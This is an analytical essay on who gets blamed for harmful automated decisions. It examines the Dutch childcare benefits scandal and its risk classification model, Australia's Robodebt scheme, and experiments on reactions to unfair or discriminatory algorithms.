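The experiment on punishment used small amounts of real money. A selfish decision-maker who had received no advice lost about 65 pence of £4 to punishment and still ended up with more than someone who had been generous. Punishing that person cost the evaluator about 22 pence, and the researchers carried out the choices of only one evaluator in ten. A judge who fears losing an election, or a doctor who fears a lawsuit, has far more at stake. An experiment with such small sums can show that advice reduces punishment, but not whether the reduction would be large enough to change what a judge or doctor does.

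Most of the other experiments use short stories, called *vignettes*, which have different limits. Participants know what happened, whereas real organisations may hide or dispute it. Participants also judge one error by a stranger they won't have to work with afterwards, and none of them lost a loan or went to prison because of the decision.

A bigger problem for testing the moral crumple zone is that participants in the lending experiments could assign responsibility only to the human or the AI, not to the bank that created the team or the company that built the software. A higher score for the human therefore shows that the AI got less of the blame, but it doesn't show that the software company avoided blame.

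*Don't blame me* (2026) did measure how responsible people thought the developer was. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, and the researchers tested a support system that restricted which actions they could take. The restrictions did not change how responsible participants thought the AI or its developer was. Limiting the supervisors' control therefore did not move blame towards the company, which is what we would expect from Elish's account. But these were the supervisors' own views, and a jury or the public might judge the developer differently.

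## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Most of the blame experiments asked participants to divide responsibility between a person and a program, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, lawmakers, officials, judges and a program all contributed to the harm. The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay years of benefit in full. Some families lost their homes or custody of their children, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The program did discriminate, but it only chose which claims officials would check. Most of the damage came from what happened after the check, though people often describe the scandal as the work of a discriminatory program.

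### A benefit paid in advance

The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the correct amount afterwards, so parents who have received too much must repay the difference.

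A parliamentary inquiry criticised this design in 2024. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was “blind to the people”*, the inquiry found that parents had to estimate their income without knowing exactly what counted. The government had also put the tax office in charge, although its staff were used to collecting money and its computers couldn't handle benefit payments.

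### How the model selected claims

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax office used a program called the risk classification model to choose claims for staff to check by hand. The Dutch finance ministry described the model in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before any money was paid out, the model scored every pending claim from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to contain a mistake. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims, and the number they checked depended on how many people were available, so a family whose score stayed the same could be checked in one month but not in another.

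Tax office staff built the model from examples of claims that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. It looked for features that were more common in the incorrect ones, such as a low income, existing benefit debts, a single parent or a long distance between home and childcare. Staff later gave it new examples, which changed the weight of each feature.

Those examples were reliable only if staff had judged the claims correctly. The ministry admits that staff wrongly corrected claims when parents didn't send documents or the office failed to record them properly. If such claims went into the model as examples of mistakes, it would have learned to pick out families who struggled with paperwork. The tax office also added some randomly selected claims, which helps find mistakes outside the kinds of claims the model already selects, but doesn't help if staff misjudge the claims. The American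 child-protection scores had a similar weakness because they predicted an agency's decisions.

The model used Dutch nationality as a feature, and not having it raised an applicant's score. The ministry gives two reasons for including the feature. Staff believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes, and the press was reporting heavily on the "Bulgarian fraud", a 2013 affair in which gangs allegedly brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the feature that year.

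As the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, the weight of the nationality feature fell. The tax office removed the feature from the childcare model in October 2018. The Dutch privacy regulator later ruled that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

Unlike Kentucky's fixed checklist, this model learned from use, which makes it closer to the machines that worried Matthias. But officials themselves decided to include nationality, and they received a warning the year the model started, so there is no responsibility gap for that part of the harm.

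### What officials saw and did

The officials who checked the selected claims saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared each claim with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong.

Automation bias in its usual form therefore can't explain much of what followed, because officials couldn't defer to a score they never saw. They may still have been more suspicious of a claim because it had been sent to them for review. Hiding the score also meant that officials didn't know why a claim had been selected, so they had to look for any fault at all. An official who knew that a claim stood out because of the distance to the nursery could have asked about that and closed the case. Parents couldn't find out the reason either, and according to Amnesty International, the tax office consistently refused to explain which information it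 considered wrong or which evidence was missing.

Accounts differ on whether families kept receiving money during a check. Amnesty International writes that selection for a check immediately suspended a family's payments. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, new applicants sometimes waited several months, while existing recipients kept receiving their old amount and waited only for any increase. The ministry had an interest in playing down the harm, but even on its account a check could put a family in difficulty. For example, a parent who received €1,000 a month for one child and claimed €1,800 when a second child started nursery would have to cover the other €800 a month during the check.

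### All or nothing

A check that found a mistake was ruinous for parents, because the tax office interpreted the law to mean that those who missed any condition were entitled to nothing. Parents could lose the whole benefit over a missing signature on the nursery contract, or a late or incomplete payment of their own share of the costs. NL Times also mentions a typing error in a child's date of birth.

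Suppose childcare costs a family €15,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €14,400, leaving the parents to pay €600. They pay only €500. A proportionate rule might require them to repay the state €100 or a little more, but the all-or-nothing rule requires them to repay the full €14,400. A high-income family with the same nursery bill and mistake would have to repay about €5,000, because it had received less.

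Parents with a benefit debt normally had the right to repay it over 24 months, which in this example would be €600 a month. Parents who couldn't afford this could ask for a personal plan, but the tax office refused one to anyone it had marked as acting with intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, parents whom officials had labelled fraudsters received this second mark automatically if they had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Nobody checked whether they had intended to deceive. The family in the example, whose debt arose from a missing €100, would exceed both limits.

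The rule also makes a more accurate model more harmful, contrary to the usual view. If 5% of all claims contained a small mistake and officials checked 1,000 at random, they would find about 50 families with mistakes. If the model selected 1,000 claims of which 30% contained a mistake, officials would find 300, and six times as many families would have to repay their whole benefit. The ministry says the model was meant to catch errors early and spare parents large debts. It might have done so if repayments had been proportionate to the mistakes.

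### A family in The Hague

One mother received childcare benefit for 11 years, and the tax office demanded large sums back for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that she had to repay part of the money directly, while the tax office withheld the rest from her other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance. Van Arendonk's *Rechter oordeelt* (2026) reports that the tax office reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 in total and that she lost her home twice.

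The district court in The Hague described a snowball effect. This could happen when the tax office keeps this year's benefit to pay off last year's debt. The parent then can't pay the nursery on time, and may lose this year's benefit too because of the late payment.

News reports of the judgment don't explain what first led the tax office to check her claims. The model probably didn't start her troubles, because they go back to 2007 and the model wasn't in use until 2013. It also assessed only provisional awards, not the final calculation made after each year ended.

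The State eventually accepted liability and paid her nearly €200,000, all of which went on debts. Two of her children received €8,000 each and the third €6,000 under a general scheme for victims' children. The children sued for more, and on 25 November 2026 the court held the State liable to them as well. The judges reasoned that the State could have foreseen severe financial trouble in this family and that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required it to consider the children's interests, even though the benefit rules protect the parent who applies and not the children.

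The court called the case exceptional and said the ruling doesn't apply to all victims' children. It also hasn't set an amount, partly because other problems in the family may have contributed to the harm. On 3 December, three members of parliament put questions to the government about the judgment (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, from Nijverdal, also struggled to prove what the debts did to their family. The tax office wrongly labelled them fraudsters, and they had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A court ruled in 2023 that the State had acted unlawfully. It took until September 2026 for an independent assessment to link the family's psychological problems to the scandal, which their lawyer called a first in a civil case, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026).

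### Discrimination by the model and by people

The best figures on discrimination come from the national human rights institute. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* compares how often different procedures affected recipients of foreign and Dutch origin:

| Procedure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
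| Simple rule selecting claims for large benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF, a programme of fraud investigations | 16.10 | Ended in 2018 |
| Mark for intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on the tax office's fraud blacklist (estimate from a sample) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, explains that these figures are *odds ratios*, so the first, 8.39, doesn't necessarily mean "eight times more likely". The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. If the model picked 10 in every 10,000 parents of Dutch origin, a ratio of 8.39 would mean it picked about 83 in every 10,000 of foreign origin, or about eight times as many. If it picked 20% of the first group, the same ratio would mean it picked about 68% of the second, or only 3.4 times as many. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because the model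 selected only the highest scores.

The most lopsided procedure was CAF, in which staff followed up suspicions about childcare providers and childminding agencies. Its ratio was nearly twice the model's. Some of that imbalance may reflect which agencies staff investigated, because an agency's clients often come from the same community. Even so, it is hard to argue that the tax office would have treated people equally if it had left the selection to its staff.

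There is other evidence of profiling by hand. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* says the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The model's nationality feature can't have caused this, since it treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

Removing that feature wouldn't have made the model neutral. By 2018 it carried little weight, yet the model's ratio was still 5.74. Income, family size and the other features probably accounted for much of the difference. The ministry found that the 1,000 highest scores included a disproportionate number of single parents, city residents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000. It attributes part of this to poorer families receiving larger benefits, but accepts that the model may also have been biased.

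The institute didn't adjust its ratios for income or hours of childcare, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of origin. It concluded there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group much more than others. In individual complaints, the tax office now has to prove that it didn't discriminate.

These figures don't show how much of the total harm began with the model. To work that out, investigators would need to know how many victims the model selected and how many of those victims other checks would have flagged anyway. The wrongful accusations began years before the model existed, and Amnesty International calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal. The model made the checks fall more heavily on poor and foreign-born families, but failing a check was so costly because of a separate rule.

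### Political pressure and the courts

Politicians had wanted a tougher approach for years, and the Bulgarian affair increased the pressure. The 2024 inquiry found that journalists and members of parliament had brought out the worst in each other, according to Dutch News. The tax office also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, according to Amnesty International. It could meet that goal as easily by reclaiming money from honest parents as from fraudsters. The target alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit would have the same flaw.

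Parents who appealed got little help from the courts. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed course only in 2019. Appeals also could not easily expose discrimination. The human rights institute points out that administrative judges look mainly at the written reasons for a decision and may never examine how the tax office chose whom to check. A judge could find a mistake in a parent's file without learning that officials had rarely checked other parents who made the same mistake.

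These rulings probably protected officials from blame better than any risk score could. An official who reclaimed a family's entire benefit could cite the law and the country's highest administrative court, while one who let a family keep most of it would have had to justify that decision.

### Who answered for it

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month. Rutte also led the next cabinet, so the resignation was a limited penalty for him.

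The privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million, and the finance ministry received a separate fine of €3.7 million, according to Dutch News' *Van Rij admits institutional racism is a problem at Dutch tax office* (2022). Such fines have little force against a government because the money moves from one part of the state to another.

In May 2022, the government acknowledged that institutional racism had played a part. The accounting firm PwC had examined a secret list of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, which the tax office had compiled using signs such as a second nationality or donations to a mosque. PwC found that staff had singled out people with "non-Western" nationalities. Deputy finance minister Marnix van Rij said that "unconscious patterns" had crept in unnoticed. That may describe some of what happened, but not an official's email about "yet another fraudulent asylum seeker".

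At that point nobody had been dismissed. The prosecution service had decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. Dutch law gives the State immunity from prosecution, so a criminal case would have had to prove an offence by individuals.

The 2024 inquiry spread responsibility most widely, finding that the cabinet and parliament had made bad laws and failed to fix them, that government agencies had acted unlawfully, and that the courts had offered no protection. The Council of State had already apologised in 2021. The inquiry also warned that many errors remained in the system and that another scandal could easily follow.

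The parents took the blame while the scandal lasted, because the tax office treated its own harsh rule as proof of their dishonesty. Once the truth came out, the blame fell on institutions, and very little of it on individuals. Elish's moral crumple zone doesn't describe this outcome. The government didn't single out a junior official to blame, and the tax office had built the model itself, so there was no outside software company to protect.

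### Compensation and the 20,000

The cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and expected a few thousand, but 44,000 people received money. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each had received €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total.

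The dispute is about whether the tax office wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. If it had not, the government treated them as victims, because they had had no chance to defend themselves. The government generally believed parents who said they had received no letter. The tax office had records of the letters it sent, but successive ministers blocked staff from using them. The government's audit service confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and were accurate.

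NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the work and on internal emails and memos. The ministry didn't explicitly deny the findings, but said nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, because a letter in the records rules out only one ground for compensation. Some of those parents might have qualified on another, such as losing a whole year's benefit over a trivial mistake.

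NRC's sources said that ministers and senior officials feared being accused again of treating citizens unfairly. If so, the fear of blame that had once discouraged officials from being lenient was now discouraging them from checking claims. The tax office had demanded documents for everything and believed nobody, whereas the compensation scheme asked for little proof and mostly took applicants at their word.

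Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the government doesn't plan to reclaim the money or find out how much it wrongly paid, and that these parents can still apply for further damages. Reclaiming the money would mean sending large bills to thousands of families who may have spent it in good faith, which is how the scandal began. But leaving things as they are also hurts real victims. The same report links the over-generous approach to delays in helping them, and they may now face suspicion from neighbours who read that nearly half of the recipients didn't deserve the money.

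By 2026, officials had finished nearly all the basic assessments, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for additional damage are moving much more slowly. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026, but needed to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. Those figures imply a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until the middle of 2029 to clear at 300 a month. A bill sent to parliament in October would clarify the deadlines and the support that councils offer victims, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

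Dutch News reports that more than 1,600 children were removed from affected homes. An independent commission led by Mariëtte Hamer concluded that the removals probably wouldn't have happened if someone had dealt with the effects of the scandal sooner. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government promised to review all these children's files but has so far not done so, which is another grievance for the families.

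### Unequal harm and lost trust

The human rights institute's figures are strong evidence that the tax office treated people of foreign origin differently. Equinet reports that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, also found that about half of the recognised victims were born abroad. But if many of the people whom the government recognised weren't victims, the recognised group may not be a reliable guide to who was harmed.

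*What the Dutch benefits scandal and policy's focus on ‘fraud’ can teach* (2025) argues that the scandal hit families with roots in the Dutch Caribbean and Suriname especially hard, and links this to the Netherlands' colonial past. People from the Dutch Caribbean hold Dutch nationality, so the model's nationality feature would not have counted against them. If they were hit harder than others, the cause must be the model's other features or decisions that people made.

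The scandal's effect on trust in government is much less clear. VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration* describes "significant damage" to public trust, particularly among people who suffered discrimination, but does not measure it. The interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) told parliament that discrimination by public bodies harms trust. Both claims are plausible, but neither is supported by figures from before and after the scandal.

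The evidence about victims' children is more direct. The Hamer commission held formal sessions with 35 children and 64 parents and studied families' files. A member of the commission says in Universiteit Leiden's *Public Administration student Benito investigated benefits scandal* that the children often have no trust in the government or in child welfare services. These interviews are good evidence of how those children feel, but they can't show how common the feeling is among all victims' children, or how much of it comes from the benefit debts and how much from being taken from home.

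The scandal's effect on the wider public's trust would be hard to isolate in national opinion polls, because the cabinet fell during the pandemic, when many other things were changing people's opinion of the government. A better study would follow victims and similar parents whom the tax office never checked, and compare how their trust changed. It could also include people of Caribbean, Moroccan or Turkish descent who never claimed the benefit, since they may have concluded that the government would treat them the same way. VU Amsterdam's project uses interviews, theatre dialogues and an analysis of social media. Old posts could give some idea of attitudes before the scandal, but people who post about the tax office aren't typical of the public. Experiments can test how unfair decisions affect people's attitudes, but they can't reproduce the effects of ten years of debt on a family.

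### Australia's Robodebt

In the Netherlands, an official looked at each claim that the model selected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed that step. The welfare agency compared what people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. It divided the annual figure by 26 to get a fortnightly average, although benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose someone is unemployed for half the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 each fortnight. If each dollar above A$150 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, they appear to owe A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525, when they owe nothing. Staff had previously asked employers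 for pay records in many such cases, but under Robodebt people had to find old payslips and disprove the debt themselves.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging in this way would need a change in the law. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about this, but Morrison rejects that finding. In a sealed chapter, the commission also referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. The government promised in 2020 to refund A$721 million, agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

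A human check would have stopped many of the Australian debts, because a look at a person's payslips would have shown that the averaged income was wrong. Human checks helped Dutch parents much less, because officials often found a real mistake, and the tax office and the courts read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit. Australia also went further in naming individuals. In 2024, its public service commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct.

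## Experiments on how people react to unfair automated decisions

The Dutch scandal mainly damaged relations between families and the state, but unfair automated decisions could also change how people treat one another. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- After software treats people unfairly, they might become less willing to punish wrongdoing by others.
- People who lose out might resent those who gain, even if those who gain had no say in the decision.
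- The public might be less angry about discrimination by software, and so protest less.

Experiments have tested the early steps of these processes much better than the later ones.

### Paying to punish a stranger

In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage game. In the first stage, either an AI or another human divides money or time. The participant gets much less than somebody else and can't object. In the second, the participant can give up money to punish a different human who has treated someone unfairly.

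Here is one round with invented amounts. An AI divides $10, giving Ana $2 and another player $8. Ana then learns about two people who had nothing to do with that decision. Ben had $10 to share with a stranger and kept $9, while Carla shared hers equally. Ana must choose between two options:

| Ana's choice | Ana gets | Ben gets | Carla gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't punish Ben | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Punish Ben | $5 | $0 | $5 |

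Punishing Ben costs Ana $1 and brings her no benefit. Researchers call this *prosocial punishment* because it helps uphold rules that protect other people.

Zhang and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,425 people in total. The table shows how many chose to punish:

| Experiment | Participants | After unfair AI | After unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: money in both stages | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
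| 2a: a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b: a year after its release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3: time in the first stage, real consequences in the second | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The gap was between 7 and 13 percentage points. The effects are small, equivalent to correlations of about 0.10 to 0.15, but all in the same direction. The gap hardly changed after ChatGPT made AI familiar, and it was largest in the experiment with real consequences.

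Far more people punished in the later experiments than in the first, probably because punishing Ben now also rewarded Carla, a fair player whom the first experiment didn't include. Because participants had two reasons to punish, the later results can't distinguish a weaker wish to punish from a weaker wish to reward fairness. The first experiment isolates the wish to punish, but its evidence is the weakest of the four (*p* = 0.029).

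Zhang and colleagues propose that people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfair split, and so feel less need to punish injustice afterwards. They call the result *AI-induced indifference*, but the comparison doesn't show that the AI made people more indifferent, because every participant had received an unfair split. If 77% of people would punish Ben after a fair split, then unfair treatment by an AI made participants in the last experiment more indifferent. If only 64% would, unfair treatment by the AI had no effect, and unfair treatment by a human made people more willing to punish. The difference in blame could explain either result, and adding a group who had received a fair split would help to decide between them.

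In The Next Web's *Unfair decisions by AI could make us indifferent to bad behaviour* (2024), three of the researchers give whistleblowing and consumer boycotts as everyday examples of prosocial punishment. Whistleblowers risk far more than players in a game. This kind of indifference could divide a society only if wrongdoers also noticed that they were getting away with more and behaved worse, which the game didn't test.

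It would also help to vary how many points people must give up to punish. In *Outraged AI* (2025), which compared humans with language models, participants had to give up between 0 and 9 points to punish someone who had split 30 points unfairly. Varying the amount after an unfair decision by an AI would show how much less people are willing to give up, and not only how many refuse to punish at one fixed amount.

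*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) provides some indirect evidence against the idea that AI weakens social norms in general. In the study, groups of four played a repeated game in which everyone does better if all contribute to a shared pot. Cooperation depended on how players behaved and not on whether they were human or AI. But the AI in this game played alongside people, which is quite different from deciding what they get.

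### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, provides further evidence that people react less strongly to unfair software than to unfair people. It reports eight studies of sexism in hiring. The studies had more than 3,900 participants from the United States, Canada and Norway, according to *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022).

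Most participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. In the first stage of its hiring process, either an algorithm or a human specialist gave each applicant one to five stars, systematically rating women lower than men. A committee then chose from the top-rated applicants. The algorithm was therefore a decision-support tool, but its ratings kept most women from reaching the committee.

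In the main test, participants' outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 73 when the human had. They also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. Bigman and colleagues call the gap the *algorithmic outrage deficit*.

At first, with 240 participants, the difference in outrage was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098), so the researchers expanded the study to about 800. They did the same in a later study. Adding people after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the additions in advance, and the results remained significant after a standard statistical correction. Five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, found the same deficit in outrage.

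In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, a team in China (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that participants reacted less strongly to discrimination based on education, age or gender when it came from an AI rather than a human. The gap was about 0.5 points for moral judgements and about 1.1 points for emotions and behaviour. People may recognise the wrong almost as clearly when an AI commits it, but feel less about it and be less ready to act.

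### Holding the company liable

In their last study, Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men to imagine that rejected women were suing the company for intentional discrimination. The men's support for holding the company liable averaged 49 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 67 when the human had.

This may be right, because the lawsuit required proof of discriminatory intent, and an algorithm has no dislike of women. The managers could have acted with intent by knowingly keeping a program that marked women down, but the story didn't include what they knew. US law also allows some claims based on a practice's unequal effects, without proof of intent, and the study didn't cover those. It shows only that an algorithm could help a company against one kind of claim.

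The study also left out the group that suffered the discrimination. In the British experiment, the drop in outrage was clear among men but borderline among women (*p* = 0.052). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, a campaign against a sexist algorithm might find it harder to attract male allies than to mobilise women.

### When the outrage returns

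People were just as angry at an algorithm as at a human when they learned that sexists had built it. In one study, participants imagined that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. Some of them also read about the company that had programmed the algorithm:

| Who discriminated | Average outrage, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company hostile to women | 5.83 |
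| An algorithm, with nothing said about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company run by women, with equal pay | 4.96 |

This supports the idea that people's anger depends on whether they see prejudice behind a decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* similarly found that when an AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants put more blame on its developer and user, but not on the AI itself.

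The bottom row is less reassuring because outrage fell when the programmers seemed to have good intentions, even though women lost the same jobs in every version. A company could therefore reduce public anger by advertising the diversity of its staff without fixing the algorithm. It could also say nothing about who built the program, which lowered outrage a little in this study.

Making the algorithm seem human didn't work as well. Participants who read that it had formed its own "tastes and social preferences" thought it more prejudiced, but they were no more outraged than those who read that it was a mathematical tool. Hu and colleagues, however, strengthened people's reactions by both presenting the AI as more humanlike and changing what people expected of it. The humanlike presentation may have needed the change in expectations to have an effect.

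Teaching people about AI may not help either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger outrage deficit. They may have understood, correctly, that biased data can produce a biased program without anyone intending it, but the lack of intent doesn't reduce the harm to applicants.

Companies don't always benefit when people react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm. In another study, participants were angrier from the start at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human, with anger scores of 24 and 11 out of 100. News of discrimination raised the scores to 65 and 60, a difference that was not statistically significant. The news raised anger less at the company that used an algorithm, but using one had already made participants angrier.

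When participants compared two discriminating companies directly, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 versus 60). They also gave a company less credit for hiring more women when an algorithm, rather than a person, had helped it do so. A company that uses an algorithm may therefore get slightly less blame for discriminating and less credit for treating people fairly.

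### Disliking the person who got more turns

If people blame the software less, they might direct some of their resentment at whoever its decision favored. Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this with a cooperative version of Tetris in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*. Malte Jung, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm* (2023) that they wanted to understand how such decisions affect how people see and treat each other.

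Cosmos' *Unfair! When AI-controlled Tetris turns sour* describes an experiment in which two players worked together to place falling blocks, with only one in control at a time. An algorithm always allocated the turns, but the researchers told some of the 232 participants that a human did. Some pairs got equal turns, while in others one player got 90% and the other 10%.

Players who got fewer turns liked their teammate less, even when they knew an algorithm had allocated the turns. Their share of the turns didn't change their opinion of the allocator. The teammate hadn't chosen the split, so this looks like misdirected resentment.

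Boredom or a teammate's bad play might also explain why players with few turns liked their teammate less, since a player with 10% of the turns spends most of the game watching. To test for resentment, researchers could use the same unequal split in every game but tell some players that it was a fair reward for earlier performance. If those players liked their teammate just as little, unfairness would not be the cause.

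The players with more turns saw their teammate as less dominant when an AI had allocated the turns, but not when they thought a human had. Perhaps they took the AI's decision as a sign of who was the better player. If so, an automated decision could affect people's status as well as their share, because those who gain might conclude that they deserved the larger share.

The experiment shows that an unequal split can affect how a player feels about a teammate. It doesn't show that the dislike spreads to everyone who resembles that teammate, which would have to happen for a biased algorithm to set whole groups against each other. Researchers could use Zhang and colleagues' game to test whether people act on such resentment, by letting participants take money from the player who received the larger share in the first stage.

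### A bank that favours men

In *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Utz (2024) predicted that women would judge a loan-decision algorithm that favours men more harshly than men would.

In two experiments, with 594 and 399 people, participants imagined applying to a bank for a large loan. They saw how often the bank's algorithm had lent to men and women who then couldn't repay. In the fair version, the rates were almost identical. In the biased version, the algorithm had made this mistake for 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women, which Utz widened to 12.8% and 4.2% in the second experiment. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the algorithm put certain groups at a disadvantage:

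| Algorithm | Men, first experiment | Women, first experiment | Men, second experiment | Women, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4.49 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.65 |
| Favours men | 5.20 | 5.06 | 5.24 | 5.28 |

Men and women agreed about the biased algorithm, but women found the unbiased one more discriminatory than men did. The paper's abstract is confusing on this point because one sentence says that women rated the "unfair" algorithm as less fair than men did. In the second experiment, the pattern was statistically clear only among participants who had understood the figures.

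One explanation is that women expect algorithms to work against them and are suspicious of even a fair one. If so, removing bias might not prevent division, because the two groups could still disagree about whether the corrected system was fair.

The first experiment also included an algorithm that favoured married people over single people. Single people rated it slightly more discriminatory than married people did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

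These results are weak evidence against resentment between groups. Many participants didn't understand who had benefited. In the first experiment, only 47% of those who saw the algorithm that favoured men identified it correctly, and 29% thought it favoured women. It is also doubtful that getting a loan you can't repay is a benefit. Nobody in the story learned whether the bank had approved their own application, which may matter more. Utz notes that *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) found that people consider an algorithm fairer when its decision favours them.

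People disagree about algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 1,193 people about software that advises on hiring or bail. Participants of all political leanings, races and genders condemned an algorithm that favoured historically privileged groups. When it favoured historically marginalised groups, conservatives found the hiring version as bad as discrimination, while liberals rated it as highly as an algorithm that treated everyone equally. For the bail version, members of the racial majority and racial minorities disagreed.

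The disagreement partly reflected different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants about historical injustice didn't change their views of the algorithms. An attempt to correct for past discrimination could therefore cause more open conflict than the original discrimination, which nearly everyone opposes once they know about it. But Lima and colleagues measured opinions of the algorithms, not of the people who would benefit, so they didn't test resentment directly.

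### From anger to protest

Bigman and colleagues warn that weaker outrage could make people less likely to act together against discrimination. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) tested this link in *When AI is sexist* with 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States. Each participant read an invented news report about AI discriminating against women, a similar report about human experts or officials doing so, or a report on an unrelated topic.

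In both countries, participants thought discrimination by AI threatened women less than discrimination by humans did. In Türkiye, for instance, they rated the threat an average of 4.5 out of 7 for AI and 5.6 for humans. But their willingness to donate money, sign a petition or join a protest for women's equal treatment didn't differ significantly between the groups.

This does little to rule out an effect on protest. Reading about human discrimination had no detectable effect on people's willingness to act either, so the experiment could hardly show that reading about discrimination by AI had a smaller one. Many participants were also willing to act before they read anything. Women in the Turkish study averaged almost 6 out of 7, at a time when the murders of several women had been in the news.

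American men who read about discrimination by humans expressed less favourable attitudes towards women than men who read the unrelated report, but men who read about AI discrimination did not. This unexpected result complicates the idea that algorithmic discrimination is especially divisive, although the difference between the human and AI versions was not quite significant (*p* = 0.061). It suggests that blaming people for discrimination can make some members of the advantaged group defensive. If so, weaker outrage at AI discrimination might leave an injustice in place while causing less open hostility between groups.

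Outside experiments, people have been angry enough about an algorithm to protest. In August 2020, after the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given their students. It tended to lower grades at state schools and was more likely to raise them at private schools. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), named after the students' chant, describes days of protest against class discrimination. The government abandoned the adjusted grades within days.

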